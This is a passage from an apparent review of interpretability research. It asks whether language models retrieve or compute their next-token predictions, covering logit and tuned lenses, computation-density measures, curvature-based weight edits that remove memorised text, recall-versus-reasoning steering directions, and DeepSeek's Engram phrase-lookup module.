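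The groups also cover few predictions. Some group could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues say that the remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that their method missed. Researchers are therefore still far from being able to count predictions by function.

### Memorised and inferred transition rules

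In ordinary language models, nobody knows in advance how a prediction should be classified. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, avoided this problem by training small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences. Each sequence was produced by a Markov chain, which moves between ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They drew a fixed set of *K* chains at random and trained the transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these chains.

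The network could do this by storing the chains' probabilities or by estimating them from the sequence. It could also use either counts of single states or counts of neighbouring pairs. This gives four ideal predictors:

| Predictor | What it takes from the sequence | What it predicts with |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | how often each state occurs | those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | those frequencies |
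| 1-Mem | the chain's identity, inferred from single states | the chain's stored probabilities |
| 2-Mem | the chain's identity, inferred from pairs | the chain's stored probabilities |

In a simplified example with three states, the sequence so far is A B A B A C A B C A. Half of its states are A, so 1-Gen gives A a probability of 50%. The current state is A, and the four earlier A's were followed by B three times and by C once, so 2-Gen gives B 75% and C 25%. If the sequence looks like one from a stored chain in which A leads to B 60% of the time, the two memorising predictors give B about 60%.

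Gibson and colleagues compared each network's output with all four predictors, on sequences from the training chains and from new ones. Every network began close to 1-Gen. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem, and failed on new chains. Those trained on more than 94 switched abruptly to 2-Gen, which works on any chain. Many of these later began memorising, provided *K* was below about 7,000. The 7,000 figure is an estimate based on how quickly the time until memorisation grows with *K*.

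Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race during training, in which the circuit that becomes useful first holds back the other. The threshold is not a limit on what the network can store. Slowing the learning of the 2-Gen circuit roughly doubled it, and giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it tenfold. With exactly 94 chains, some networks soon learned 2-Gen and others had not after 50,000 training steps, although they differed only in their random starting point.

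The two pair-based strategies use different circuits. In 2-Gen, the first attention layer marks each position with the state before it. The second attends to positions marked with the current state and averages the states at those positions, which is an induction rule applied to counts. In 2-Mem, the first attention layer and MLP block encode each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes into one vector, and the last MLP block uses this vector and the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the averaged vector from one chain's sequence into another chain's sequence, the network predicted with the first chain's probabilities.

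This is good evidence that one architecture can develop separate circuits for memorised and inferred rules. The circuits differ in whether the probabilities come from the weights or the context, but this doesn't separate lookup from computation. The memorising network must infer which chain produced a sequence it wasn't trained on, while the generalising network looks up earlier occurrences of the current state. The networks also mostly followed one strategy at a time for all sequences, whereas a language model might change strategy from one token to the next.

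### Every component as a lookup

A more general argument suggests that looking for separate lookup components is a mistake. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write attention heads and MLP blocks in the same form:

output = *φ*(*S*₁) *U*₁ + *φ*(*S*₂) *U*₂ + … + *φ*(*S*ₙ) *U*ₙ

Each score *S*ᵢ measures how well the current vector matches a key, and *φ* turns the scores into weights for the values *U*ᵢ. In an MLP block the entries are neurons, and in a head they are the tokens so far. If this is what "lookup" means, every step in the network except the embedding and the normalisation is a lookup, so the term can't be used to distinguish predicting "time" after "once upon a" from predicting the answer to a long sum. MLP blocks and heads still differ in where their values come from. An MLP block's values are fixed weights, while a head computes its values from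 the current text.

Chen and colleagues use this form to trace how much each component contributes to a prediction. They start from votes measured relative to the average output vector, a correction that Scott's votes lack. The resulting scores for how strongly components influence one another predicted the effects of ablation well in Pythia models of five sizes (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers). But a component's contribution sometimes differed from its causal effect. On sentences where GPT-2 small must pick the name that occurs only once, first-layer components received a lot of credit, but they received about as much on control sentences where no name was repeated and the task was therefore absent.

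In layers 2 to 6, heads that earlier research had shown to matter for the task appeared in the traced routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control sentences. In layers 7 and 8 the drop was only about 15 points, which is within the range for other components, so the comparison distinguishes these heads less well there. It would still be a useful check on Scott's readout multiplicity, because a component that favours "the" in every sentence would still favour it when the relevant words change. However, it is difficult to find a matching control for each sentence of ordinary text.

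### Information the model does not use

Evidence of an intermediate result is often taken as evidence of computation. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested that step on a task with a known formula. They trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The digit for *B* to the power *D* is

⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod" gives the remainder after division. For *N* = 47, *B* = 5 and *D* = 1, the steps give 47/5 = 9.4, then 9, then a remainder of 4. This is the middle digit of 142, which is 47 in base 5. The networks got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of *N* and *B* absent from training.

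The intermediate results also seemed to be present in the network. At the token for *D*, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal vector) could predict *N*/*B*ᴰ with an *R*² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 using only *N*, *B* and *D* themselves. But probes could read much of the same information from untrained networks, so this doesn't prove that the network calculates the quotient and then uses it.

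Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the token for *D* with the corresponding information from another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in *D*, the network gave that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer never changed when the other prompt differed only in *N* or only in *B*. If the answer depended on a quotient stored at the token for *D*, a different *N* should have changed it. For example, a prompt with *N* = 32 instead of 47 would have changed the digit from 4 to 1. The answer positions therefore used the token for *D* only to determine which digit to report.

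Darade and Thorat don't claim that the network never calculates the quotient. *N*, *B* and *D* reach the answer positions by mostly separate routes, and how the networks combine them there remains unexplained. But the result limits what probes can show about other models. In the athlete study, a classifier could read the sport from the early blocks, but that information may have played no part in the final answer. The evidence for "Austin" is stronger because replacing Texas with California changed the capital the model named.

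## Measuring how much processing each token needs

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, and researchers have done it for only a small share of predictions. Some researchers instead measure how much of a model is needed to produce a token, which is simpler and can be done for any token. They count layers or connections inside the network, or look for the smallest model that gives the same token. These methods produce a number rather than a label such as "retrieved" or "computed".

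### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The residual stream has the same number of entries after every layer, so anyone can compare an unfinished vector with the output vectors as if the model ended there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). If *h* is the vector after some layer and *N* is the model's final normalisation, token *v* gets the score

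logit lens score = *N*(*h*) · *U*ᵥ

In the toy model from the introduction, the scores after the attention head include only that head's contribution, so "time" has the highest score before the MLP block adds anything.

A predicted token's decision depth can mean the first layer at which it ranks first or the layer from which it stays first. If the token's rank after each of six layers is 40, 1, 5, 2, 1 and 1, its decision depth is layer 2 by the first definition and layer 5 by the second.

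In GPT-2, the leading token often settled long before the last layer, but a token that a table can easily predict may still emerge late. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and breaks off after a second "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the token ranks low until the very last layers. An induction rule would propose "plasma" immediately, so it would count as retrieved in Scott's table.

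The logit lens fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final distributions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

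One reason is that different layers may represent the same information in different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer to translate its output into the form that the last layer uses:

tuned lens score = *N*(*Ah* + *b*) · *U*ᵥ

Training brings the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. This tuned lens is much less biased, but if *h* contains almost no information about the next token, the lens's best possible output is roughly the average of all final distributions, in which common tokens have the highest probabilities.

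### Which tokens lead early

That weakness matters for the main result of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of contexts, compared with about 33% after the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first guess a common token and then refine the guess.

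Going by the figures, the final token already leads after one layer in about 15% of contexts. The share is nearly half when the model ends up predicting one of the ten most common tokens. Some of these matches may not reflect an early prediction, since always guessing "the" would also sometimes be right. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens and conclude that it reflects the information in the early layers. That could be true even if the model makes no guess at that point and the common tokens come from the lens.

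The differences between kinds of token are more informative. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation reached the top ranks earlier than adjectives, verbs and nouns. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top ranks much later than the rest. This makes sense, since "York" is easy to predict after "New". The results for these answers were similar whether Gupta and colleagues recorded the first or the last time a token crossed a given rank.

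Their token counts also help estimate how much a fixed list of common tokens would cover. The ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of English Wikipedia and the top thousand make up 60–65%, close to what Zipf's law gives. The same ten tokens make up about a third of Pythia-6.9B's predictions, so a fixed list probably covers more than the 55% of a model's top tokens estimated earlier.

On multiple-choice questions, the valid answers, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top ranks in the first half of the models' layers, and the later layers chose among them. To test this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues took the internal vector from a question about whether a review was positive or negative and inserted it into a run on an A–D question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a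 late one.

This is the closest match so far to what the word "selected" suggests, because the network narrows the options before choosing one. However, the options come from the prompt and its examples, not from a stored table, and most text contains no such list of options.

### A sudden jump on multiple-choice questions

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for a single layer at which models settle on an answer. They ranked the four letters by logit lens score after each layer and averaged, over 100 questions per dataset, the rank of the letter the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is the layer ℓ with the largest value of

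(average rank after layer ℓ − 1) − (average rank after layer ℓ)

The formula in the paper has these two terms the other way round, which would pick the layer where the answer loses the most ground, but the description and results fit the version above. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
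|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26 | 87 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24 | 63 | 80 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30 | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45 | 68 | 76 |

The name fits Qwen well. The other three models gained 8 to 17 points in later layers, so some of their answers were not yet settled at that layer. The layer stayed the same across most datasets, but for Llama it moved from 18 to 23 on the hardest dataset.

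The jump may also partly show where the logit lens can first read the answer, rather than where the model chooses it. On another dataset, Aravindan and Kejriwal tested Qwen on the same questions with the options labelled by letters or by Roman numerals. Its accuracy rose from 70% at layer 25 to a final 72% with letters, and from 57% to 77% with Roman numerals. The form of the label therefore seems to affect how early the logit lens can read the answer.

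The hard decision layer is an average for a model and a set of questions, so it can't give a depth for one token. In a preliminary test on written solutions to maths problems, Qwen's top token also tended to settle around layer 25, but the pattern was less clear.

### An early answer may go unused

A lens shows that the answer can be read from an early layer, but later layers may not use it. In Darade and Thorat's study, for example, the networks did not use the quotient that a probe could read.

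Belrose and colleagues tested this by finding the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens and removing them from the model's state. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This is good evidence that the lens mostly relies on information the model uses, but it doesn't show that each early answer is based on such information.

Stopping the model early is a weaker test. If the tuned lens gives the right token after layer 10, 10 layers and the lens are enough to produce it, but the complete model may still depend on layer 20. A better test would remove the early answer at layer 10 and let the remaining layers run. If the prediction changed, that would show that the model needed what was removed. An unchanged prediction would be harder to interpret, because later layers can compensate for a removal.

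Later layers still matter after the answer becomes readable. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had an important effect on the current prediction but very little on predictions for later tokens. These layers seem to refine the probabilities for the next token without passing much information to later tokens.

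The same study found that Llama and Qwen models seemed to use a fixed number of layers regardless of how many steps a problem required. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Gupta and colleagues that harder predictions use more depth. Both findings could be right, because the study's finding concerns which layers affect the output, while Gupta and colleagues' concerns when the final token becomes readable. Decision depth is a reasonable measure of when the token becomes readable, but a poor measure of how much processing it received.

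### How much of the network a prediction needs

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, measured breadth instead of depth. They treat the network as a graph. Each node is the vector for one token at one stage, and each connection into it carries one of the vectors that add up to it. These are the vector from the previous stage, the output of an MLP block, or what one attention head brings from one token. Their estimate for a prediction takes five steps:

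1. Run the model and measure the size of the vector on each connection by adding up the absolute values of its entries.
2. Start from the final vector and keep every incoming connection whose size reaches a threshold. Repeat this for the nodes those connections come from.
3. Set all the other connections to zero and run the model again.
4. Measure the total variation distance between the new next-token distribution and the original.
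5. Repeat with 15 thresholds and plot the distance against the share of connections kept. The area under this curve is the computation density.

For two neighbouring points on the curve, with shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ and distances *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, the area is

(*s*₂ − *s*₁) × (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂) ÷ 2

Suppose the distance is 1 with no connections, 0.6 with 20% of them, 0.2 with 60% and 0 with all of them. The three areas are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the density is 0.36. If 1% of the connections brought the distance to zero, the density would be 0.005.

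Across 13 models and 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, most densities were in the middle of the range. One fragment ends with a sentence about 17th-century mathematics and the word "Then", so almost anything could come next. Its density in OLMo2-7B was 0.8. The average rank correlation between different models' densities for the same text was 0.48, so part of the variation comes from the text.

Kervadec and colleagues had five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continue 660 prompts, then estimated how a word's frequency and position affected how dense the computation for it was. Rarer words had denser computation in every model. Density fell as the text got longer in three of the five.

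### From dense to sparse

In January 2026, Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally use dense computation. In May, the same team reported "pervasive sparsity" in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. About 30% of the connections were enough to recover the top token of OLMo2-7B in the first study, compared with about 0.1% in the second, which covered ten models including OLMo2-7B.

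The newer method differs mainly in how it chooses connections. It divides each connection's size by the total size of all connections into the same node, so a connection no longer scores highly just because all the vectors around it are large. It then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring available connection until it reaches a set number of connections. The two figures differ by a factor of about 300, which shows how much the result depends on the search method. Both are upper bounds, since a better search might find an even smaller part of the network.

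The 0.1% figure also makes the remaining computation sound smaller than it is. For a 100-token text and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, Kervadec and colleagues count 5,022,103 connections. Over 99% of these belong to attention heads, and only about 3,100 come from MLP blocks. In Qwen3-14B, MLP connections made up about 20% of the small graphs that recover the top token. If that proportion held in this example, 0.1% of the graph would include about 1,000 MLP connections, roughly a third of all the MLP connections in the model's graph.

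Recovering the whole distribution takes many more connections than recovering the top token. With 1% of the connections, the reduced networks reproduced 40–60% of the probability, and further gains required far larger graphs. The May paper describes the area behind the density score as using a logarithmic scale, but its formula uses the plain share of connections, as the January paper's does. The range from 1% to 100% therefore makes up 99% of the width, and the density score mostly reflects the gains in that range. A high density can mean that the less likely tokens are hard to reproduce, even if a tiny graph gives the right top token.

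Frequent top tokens again had lower densities (correlations from −0.22 to −0.45). Density also rose with the model's uncertainty (correlations from 0.04 to 0.37). Kervadec and colleagues report these correlations separately, so it isn't clear how much frequency matters among equally certain predictions.

The size of a vector is only a rough guide to its effect, and setting connections to zero puts the network in an unusual state. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they chose the method because testing millions of connections one by one would take too long.

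### The smallest model that gives the same token

*What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han et al., 2026) compares whole models instead of parts of one. Qwen2.5-72B first writes up to four answers to a problem, and an automatic checker selects the first correct one. The tokens of this answer are the reference tokens. Models of different sizes then predict each one, given the problem and the preceding reference tokens. A reference token's cost is the amount of processing used by the smallest model that ranks it first. If the 3B, 7B and 32B models all predict "for" but the smaller ones do not, the token is assigned the cost of the 3B model.

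Du and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations for one prediction as

cost = *A* + *Bp* + *H*

Here *A* covers the multiplications inside the layers, *H* covers scoring the vocabulary, and *B* is the computation needed to attend to each of the *p* tokens so far.

On two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks, the 0.5B model matched 91.86% to 95.24% of the reference tokens. The most expensive tenth of tokens took 63.66% to 79.54% of the estimated computation. These last figures include an assumption about tokens that no model matched, which Du and colleagues price at twice the cost of the 72B model. They also report the shares without these tokens:

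| Problems | Matched by no model (%) | Share of costliest tenth, all tokens (%) | Share of costliest tenth, matched tokens only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.76 | 79.54 | 60.11 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.49 | 71.98 | 50.85 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.14 | 63.66 | 56.72 |

The assumption matters because the largest model is much larger than the smallest. If compute were proportional to parameter count, the 0.49% of unmatched tokens on MATH-500 would require more compute than all the tokens that the 0.5B model matched.

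Some of these unmatched tokens may be unusual wordings rather than difficult steps, and the measure can't distinguish the two. Qwen2.5-72B chose its tokens partly at random, so a reference token may not have been its own top prediction. If the answer contains "therefore" where every model would have predicted "so", the token appears to need a lot of processing.

The model size a word requires seems to partly reflect how difficult the word is to predict. Words that required larger Qwen models also tended to require larger OLMo models, with a rank correlation of 0.32 after controlling for position and for the probability two other models assigned to the word. On answers written by a Llama model, the correlation was 0.42.

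### A small model's agreement is not a lookup

The 0.5B model in this study is a transformer from the family that Scott used for his main measurements, and by his method about 15% of its predictions on ordinary text are computed. If one of those predictions matched a reference token, the measure would rate that token as needing the least possible processing. The lowest-rated class can therefore contain retrieved, selected and computed tokens, and the measure can't separate them.

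The share of tokens that the small model matches can also overstate how much of an answer it could write accurately, because it is given the correct preceding tokens each time and never has to continue from its own mistakes. Du and colleagues tested it without this help by having it take over from the 72B model halfway through an answer and then hand back. One token from the small model made no measurable difference to accuracy, but 64 tokens lowered it by 9.4 percentage points. When the small model wrote the whole answer, accuracy was 54 points lower than the 72B model's.

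### How the measures would rank the same tokens

Nobody seems to have applied all three measures to tokens that Scott's method had already classified. The table shows what one might expect for four examples. Only the late appearance of "plasma" has actually been measured, in GPT-2.

| Token | Scott's class | Decision depth | Density | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plasma", copied from earlier in the text | retrieved | very late (measured) | high | small |
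| "Ephraim", the memorised name of the lock-keeper | computed | late | high | large |
| A routine closing bracket | retrieved or selected | early | low | small |
| The 9 in 36 + 59 = 95, in a model that writes one digit at a time | selected or computed | late | low | small |

"Ephraim" would probably seem demanding by all three measures, although the model only has to recall it. Names tend to appear in late layers, and rare words tend to have denser computation. Larger models memorise more, so the smallest ones may never have learned the name. If the name has several tokens, the first would probably need the most layers and the rest far fewer.

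The bracket is the easiest case. Gupta and colleagues found that punctuation appears early. Punctuation is also common enough that its density should be low. Du and colleagues found that punctuation and operators were slightly less likely than other text to require a larger model. Closing the third of several nested brackets could be harder, but none of these studies reports results for that case.

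The 9 in 95 depends on a carry, since 3 + 5 is only 8. The model has to combine several results to get the 9, so it should appear late. But digits are common tokens, which suggests a low density, and even small models can add two-digit numbers. Du and colleagues found that text with digits was slightly less likely to need a larger model. The expected density is the least certain entry in the table, because the general link between density and token frequency may not hold for arithmetic.

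One direct comparison suggests that the measures would often give different results. Du and colleagues compared their estimates of the processing each word needs with the number of layers FlexiDepth used for it. FlexiDepth is a version of Llama 3 8B that learned to skip layers. The rank correlation with the estimates from Qwen was 0.21 overall, 0.06 for copying and 0.29 for addition. It was highest for multiplication, at 0.41, but the multiplication answers were wrong. The number of layers run is also not quite the same as decision depth.

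A fuller test could record Scott's classes and all three measures for the same predictions in the Qwen2.5 family. It would have to compare tokens with similar frequencies and margins, since retrieved tokens tend to be easier to predict.

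## Separating stored associations from processing in weights and architecture

If a language model keeps its stored associations and its general methods in partly different places, researchers should be able to weaken one without much harming the other. Some test this by editing a trained model's weights or shifting its internal vectors as it runs. Others build a lookup table into the network from the start and measure what improves.

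### Finding rarely used parts of the weights

Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a given direction. A memorised passage usually has high curvature, because a small change to the right weights can stop the model from reciting it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. Each memorised passage depends on its own directions, which have little effect on other texts, so average curvature is low in those directions and higher in directions that affect predictions across many texts.

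Their edit removes the low-curvature parts of a weight matrix *W* in five steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. At each position, record the vector *a* that enters the matrix and the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
2. Average *aa*ᵀ over all positions to get a matrix *A*, and average *gg*ᵀ to get a matrix *G*.
3. Find the eigenvectors *v*ⱼ of *A* and *u*ᵢ of *G*. Their eigenvalues, *μ*ⱼ and *λ*ᵢ, measure how large the inputs and gradients typically are in those directions.
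4. Rewrite *W* as a sum of pieces *C*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, one for each pair of eigenvectors, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ. The product *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ estimates the curvature for that piece.
5. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

For example, if *G* has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and *A* has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total curvature retains only the first piece. The products are estimates because the method, K-FAC, treats the inputs and the gradients as independent.

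Researchers can control what an image classifier has to memorise, which makes it a clean test. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only image by image. The edit reduced the share of these images given the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share given the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier already had a general method for these images, but the memorised labels had been overriding it.

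For language, they edited the MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, a 32-layer model, and kept 60% of the curvature. On test passages chosen because the model had memorised them, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations it fell to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Some of the memorised text remained, since the edited model recited 13.3 tokens on average instead of 6.6 when the researchers changed where the prompts began.

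Measuring curvature may not be essential for this. Removing the weakest directions of the matrices themselves reduced recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method had a clear advantage on quotations only in the 1B version of the model.

### What the edit spares

The edit affected some tasks much more than others:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
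|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

In one maths problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original up to the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

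General damage to the model can't explain this pattern. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that trains a model to forget chosen passages. Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but lowered accuracy on school maths problems only from 67.5% to 61.0%, whereas the curvature edit lowered it to 44.7%.

The comparison comes close to a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs task X but not task Y and another kind does the reverse. This is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the effect of a single edit, which might spare Y only because Y is more robust than X. Balanced Subnet lowered accuracy by 18 points both on judging adjective order and on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, but by only 2 points on multi-step arithmetic. The curvature edit lowered accuracy by 18 points on arithmetic,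 4 on adjective order and 1 on sport. However, the model edited with Balanced Subnet sometimes repeats the word "measure", so its errors may have little to do with judging adjectives or sport.

The edit doesn't remove lookup in Scott's sense. The edited model still continues "And they all lived happily" with "ever after" and "The capital of France is" with "Paris". After the first words of *Harry Potter*, it still gives the street name "Privet Drive" but then adds "London", which is not in the book. Common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, survived much better than rare types. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. Phrases like "ever after" are the easiest to store in a lookup table, but the weights that produce them are probably useful for many texts and so have high average curvature.

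The edit is better described as separating widely used directions from rarely used ones. Arithmetic could depend on rarely used directions because the model memorised sums, because it uses many narrow rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found, or because exact calculation needs specialised weights. Merullo and colleagues say their results don't show which explanation is right.

### Generic words in MLP blocks

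Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, looked for a division of roles between MLP blocks and attention. They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences containing a trigger token. The token after each trigger is, with equal probability, either a target token chosen for that sequence or a generic token shared by all sequences. In one sequence the trigger might lead to "k" or "#", and in another to "m" or "#". The model can store the link from the trigger to "#" in its weights, but it has to find "k" or "m" in the context.

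The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about 50%, as it should. Without the second MLP block, it gave the target about 98%. The block had stored the generic association, while attention found the target.

Their mathematical analysis of a simpler model suggests why. After one training step with equal learning rates, the MLP part favours the generic token about *N* times as strongly as attention does, where *N* is the number of ordinary tokens (65 in the experiment). The MLP part therefore learns the association first, and attention then learns to focus on the targets. The two parts differ in learning speed rather than in what they can store, since a model trained without MLP blocks stored the generic association in its attention weights.

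Pythia-1B gives a similar result on a real prompt. After "Madrid is located in", it predicts "the" with 50% probability and "Spain" with 8%. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti kept only the strongest directions in some of its MLP weights, "the" fell to 3% and "Spain" rose to 30%, becoming the top token. In Scott's scheme, "the" would probably count as retrieved and "Spain" as selected or computed, since "is located in" could precede any place name.

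The original model's full continuation, "the north of Spain", also placed Madrid in the right country, though in the wrong part of it. The change to the weights mostly affected whether "Spain" came first or a few words later.

The effect on longer reasoning was mixed. With one worked example in the prompt, the same kind of truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 on school maths problems from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the usual eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy changed little and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

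The two weight studies also use incompatible labels for factual recall. Chen, Bruna and Bietti count recalling that Madrid is in Spain as reasoning, because the model must combine the subject with the rest of the sentence. Merullo and colleagues place factual recall closer to memorisation. Readers therefore need to know which definition applies before they can infer much about facts from a finding that MLP blocks store "associations" and attention does "reasoning".

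### A direction between recall and reasoning

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the residual stream while the model runs. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, started with questions that seem to need reasoning and questions that seem to need recall. They recorded the residual vector *h* at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

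*r* = average *h* for reasoning questions − average *h* for recall questions

Adding *αr* to the model's state *h* moves it towards the reasoning questions if *α* is positive and towards the recall questions if *α* is negative. If the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1) for recall, *r* would be (2, 0). With *α* = 0.2, a state of (2.5, 1) would become (2.9, 1).

The reasoning questions included school maths problems in several languages, and the recall questions included facts from PopQA and Chinese humanities exams. GPT-4o also scored how much reasoning each question in the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro needed, and these scores were used to split the test between the two groups. In all four model families, *r* separated the groups well. It also correlated closely with GPT-4o's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B.

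Hong and colleagues then steered each group towards its own side, with the strength tuned on separate questions. Accuracy changed as follows, in per cent:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
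| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, in both halves, so part of the benefit may come from getting the models to answer multiple-choice questions properly. OLMo 2 7B's 11.5% on GSM8K is far below the 67.5% that Merullo and colleagues measured, probably because the prompts were different, so the model could improve a lot without reasoning any better. Steering by a random direction, tuned in the same way, would show how much of the gain depends on *r*.

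### Other explanations for the direction

The groups differ in more than reasoning. Maths problems contain numbers, tend to be longer and need several steps, while PopQA questions are short and about names. The direction could represent any of these differences, or the model's estimate of how hard a question is. Hong and colleagues reply that the direction works across subjects, languages and question formats, which makes a superficial cue like particular words less likely. But this doesn't rule out difficulty or the need to calculate, which questions in physics, law and Chinese can share.

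The labels are uncertain too. One question asks for the speed of a sound wave when its frequency is four times as high. GPT-4o labelled it as recall, and Llama 3 8B wrongly divided the speed by four until Hong and colleagues steered it towards recall. But a student could reach the right answer by remembering that frequency doesn't affect the speed of sound or by reasoning from what the speed depends on.

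Hong and colleagues' best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which has 5,000 problems made by changing numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals, and slight steering away from reasoning raised accuracy a little on the originals. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the originals in training and answered them partly from memory. Both sets contain the same kind of problem, so task type can't explain the difference, but difficulty might if the models were less confident in their answers to the new versions.

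A stricter test would train a model on some maths problems until it had memorised them, then compare them with new problems of equal difficulty. If *r* distinguishes recall from reasoning, the two sets should lie on different sides even though the questions look alike. The direction would also need checking after that training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate recall questions from reasoning questions, but points out that studying a model at one moment can't show whether the direction changes with further training.

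### A transformer with a phrase table

Engram, a module from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, adds a lookup table of phrases to a transformer. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary transformers use several layers to recognise common phrases and names that a table could look up in one step.

After "Diana, Princess of Wales", for instance, the module looks up the last two words, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales" (assuming one token per word). It first merges tokens that differ only in details like capital letters, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. That still leaves almost 10¹⁵ possible runs of three tokens, far too many for each to have its own row. The module therefore uses eight hash functions for each length, which convert the run into row numbers by fixed arithmetic. Different phrases can share a row, but they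 are unlikely to share all eight.

Each row holds a learned vector. The module joins the vectors into one, *e*, and computes a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = *σ*(*N*(*h*) · *N*(*Ke*) ÷ √*d*)

Here *h* is the current residual vector, *d* is its dimension, *K* is a learned matrix, *N* is normalisation and *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gate scales the table's contribution before the module adds it to the residual stream, so a row that doesn't fit the context has little effect. A single module worked best at the second layer, after one round of attention had given *h* some context.

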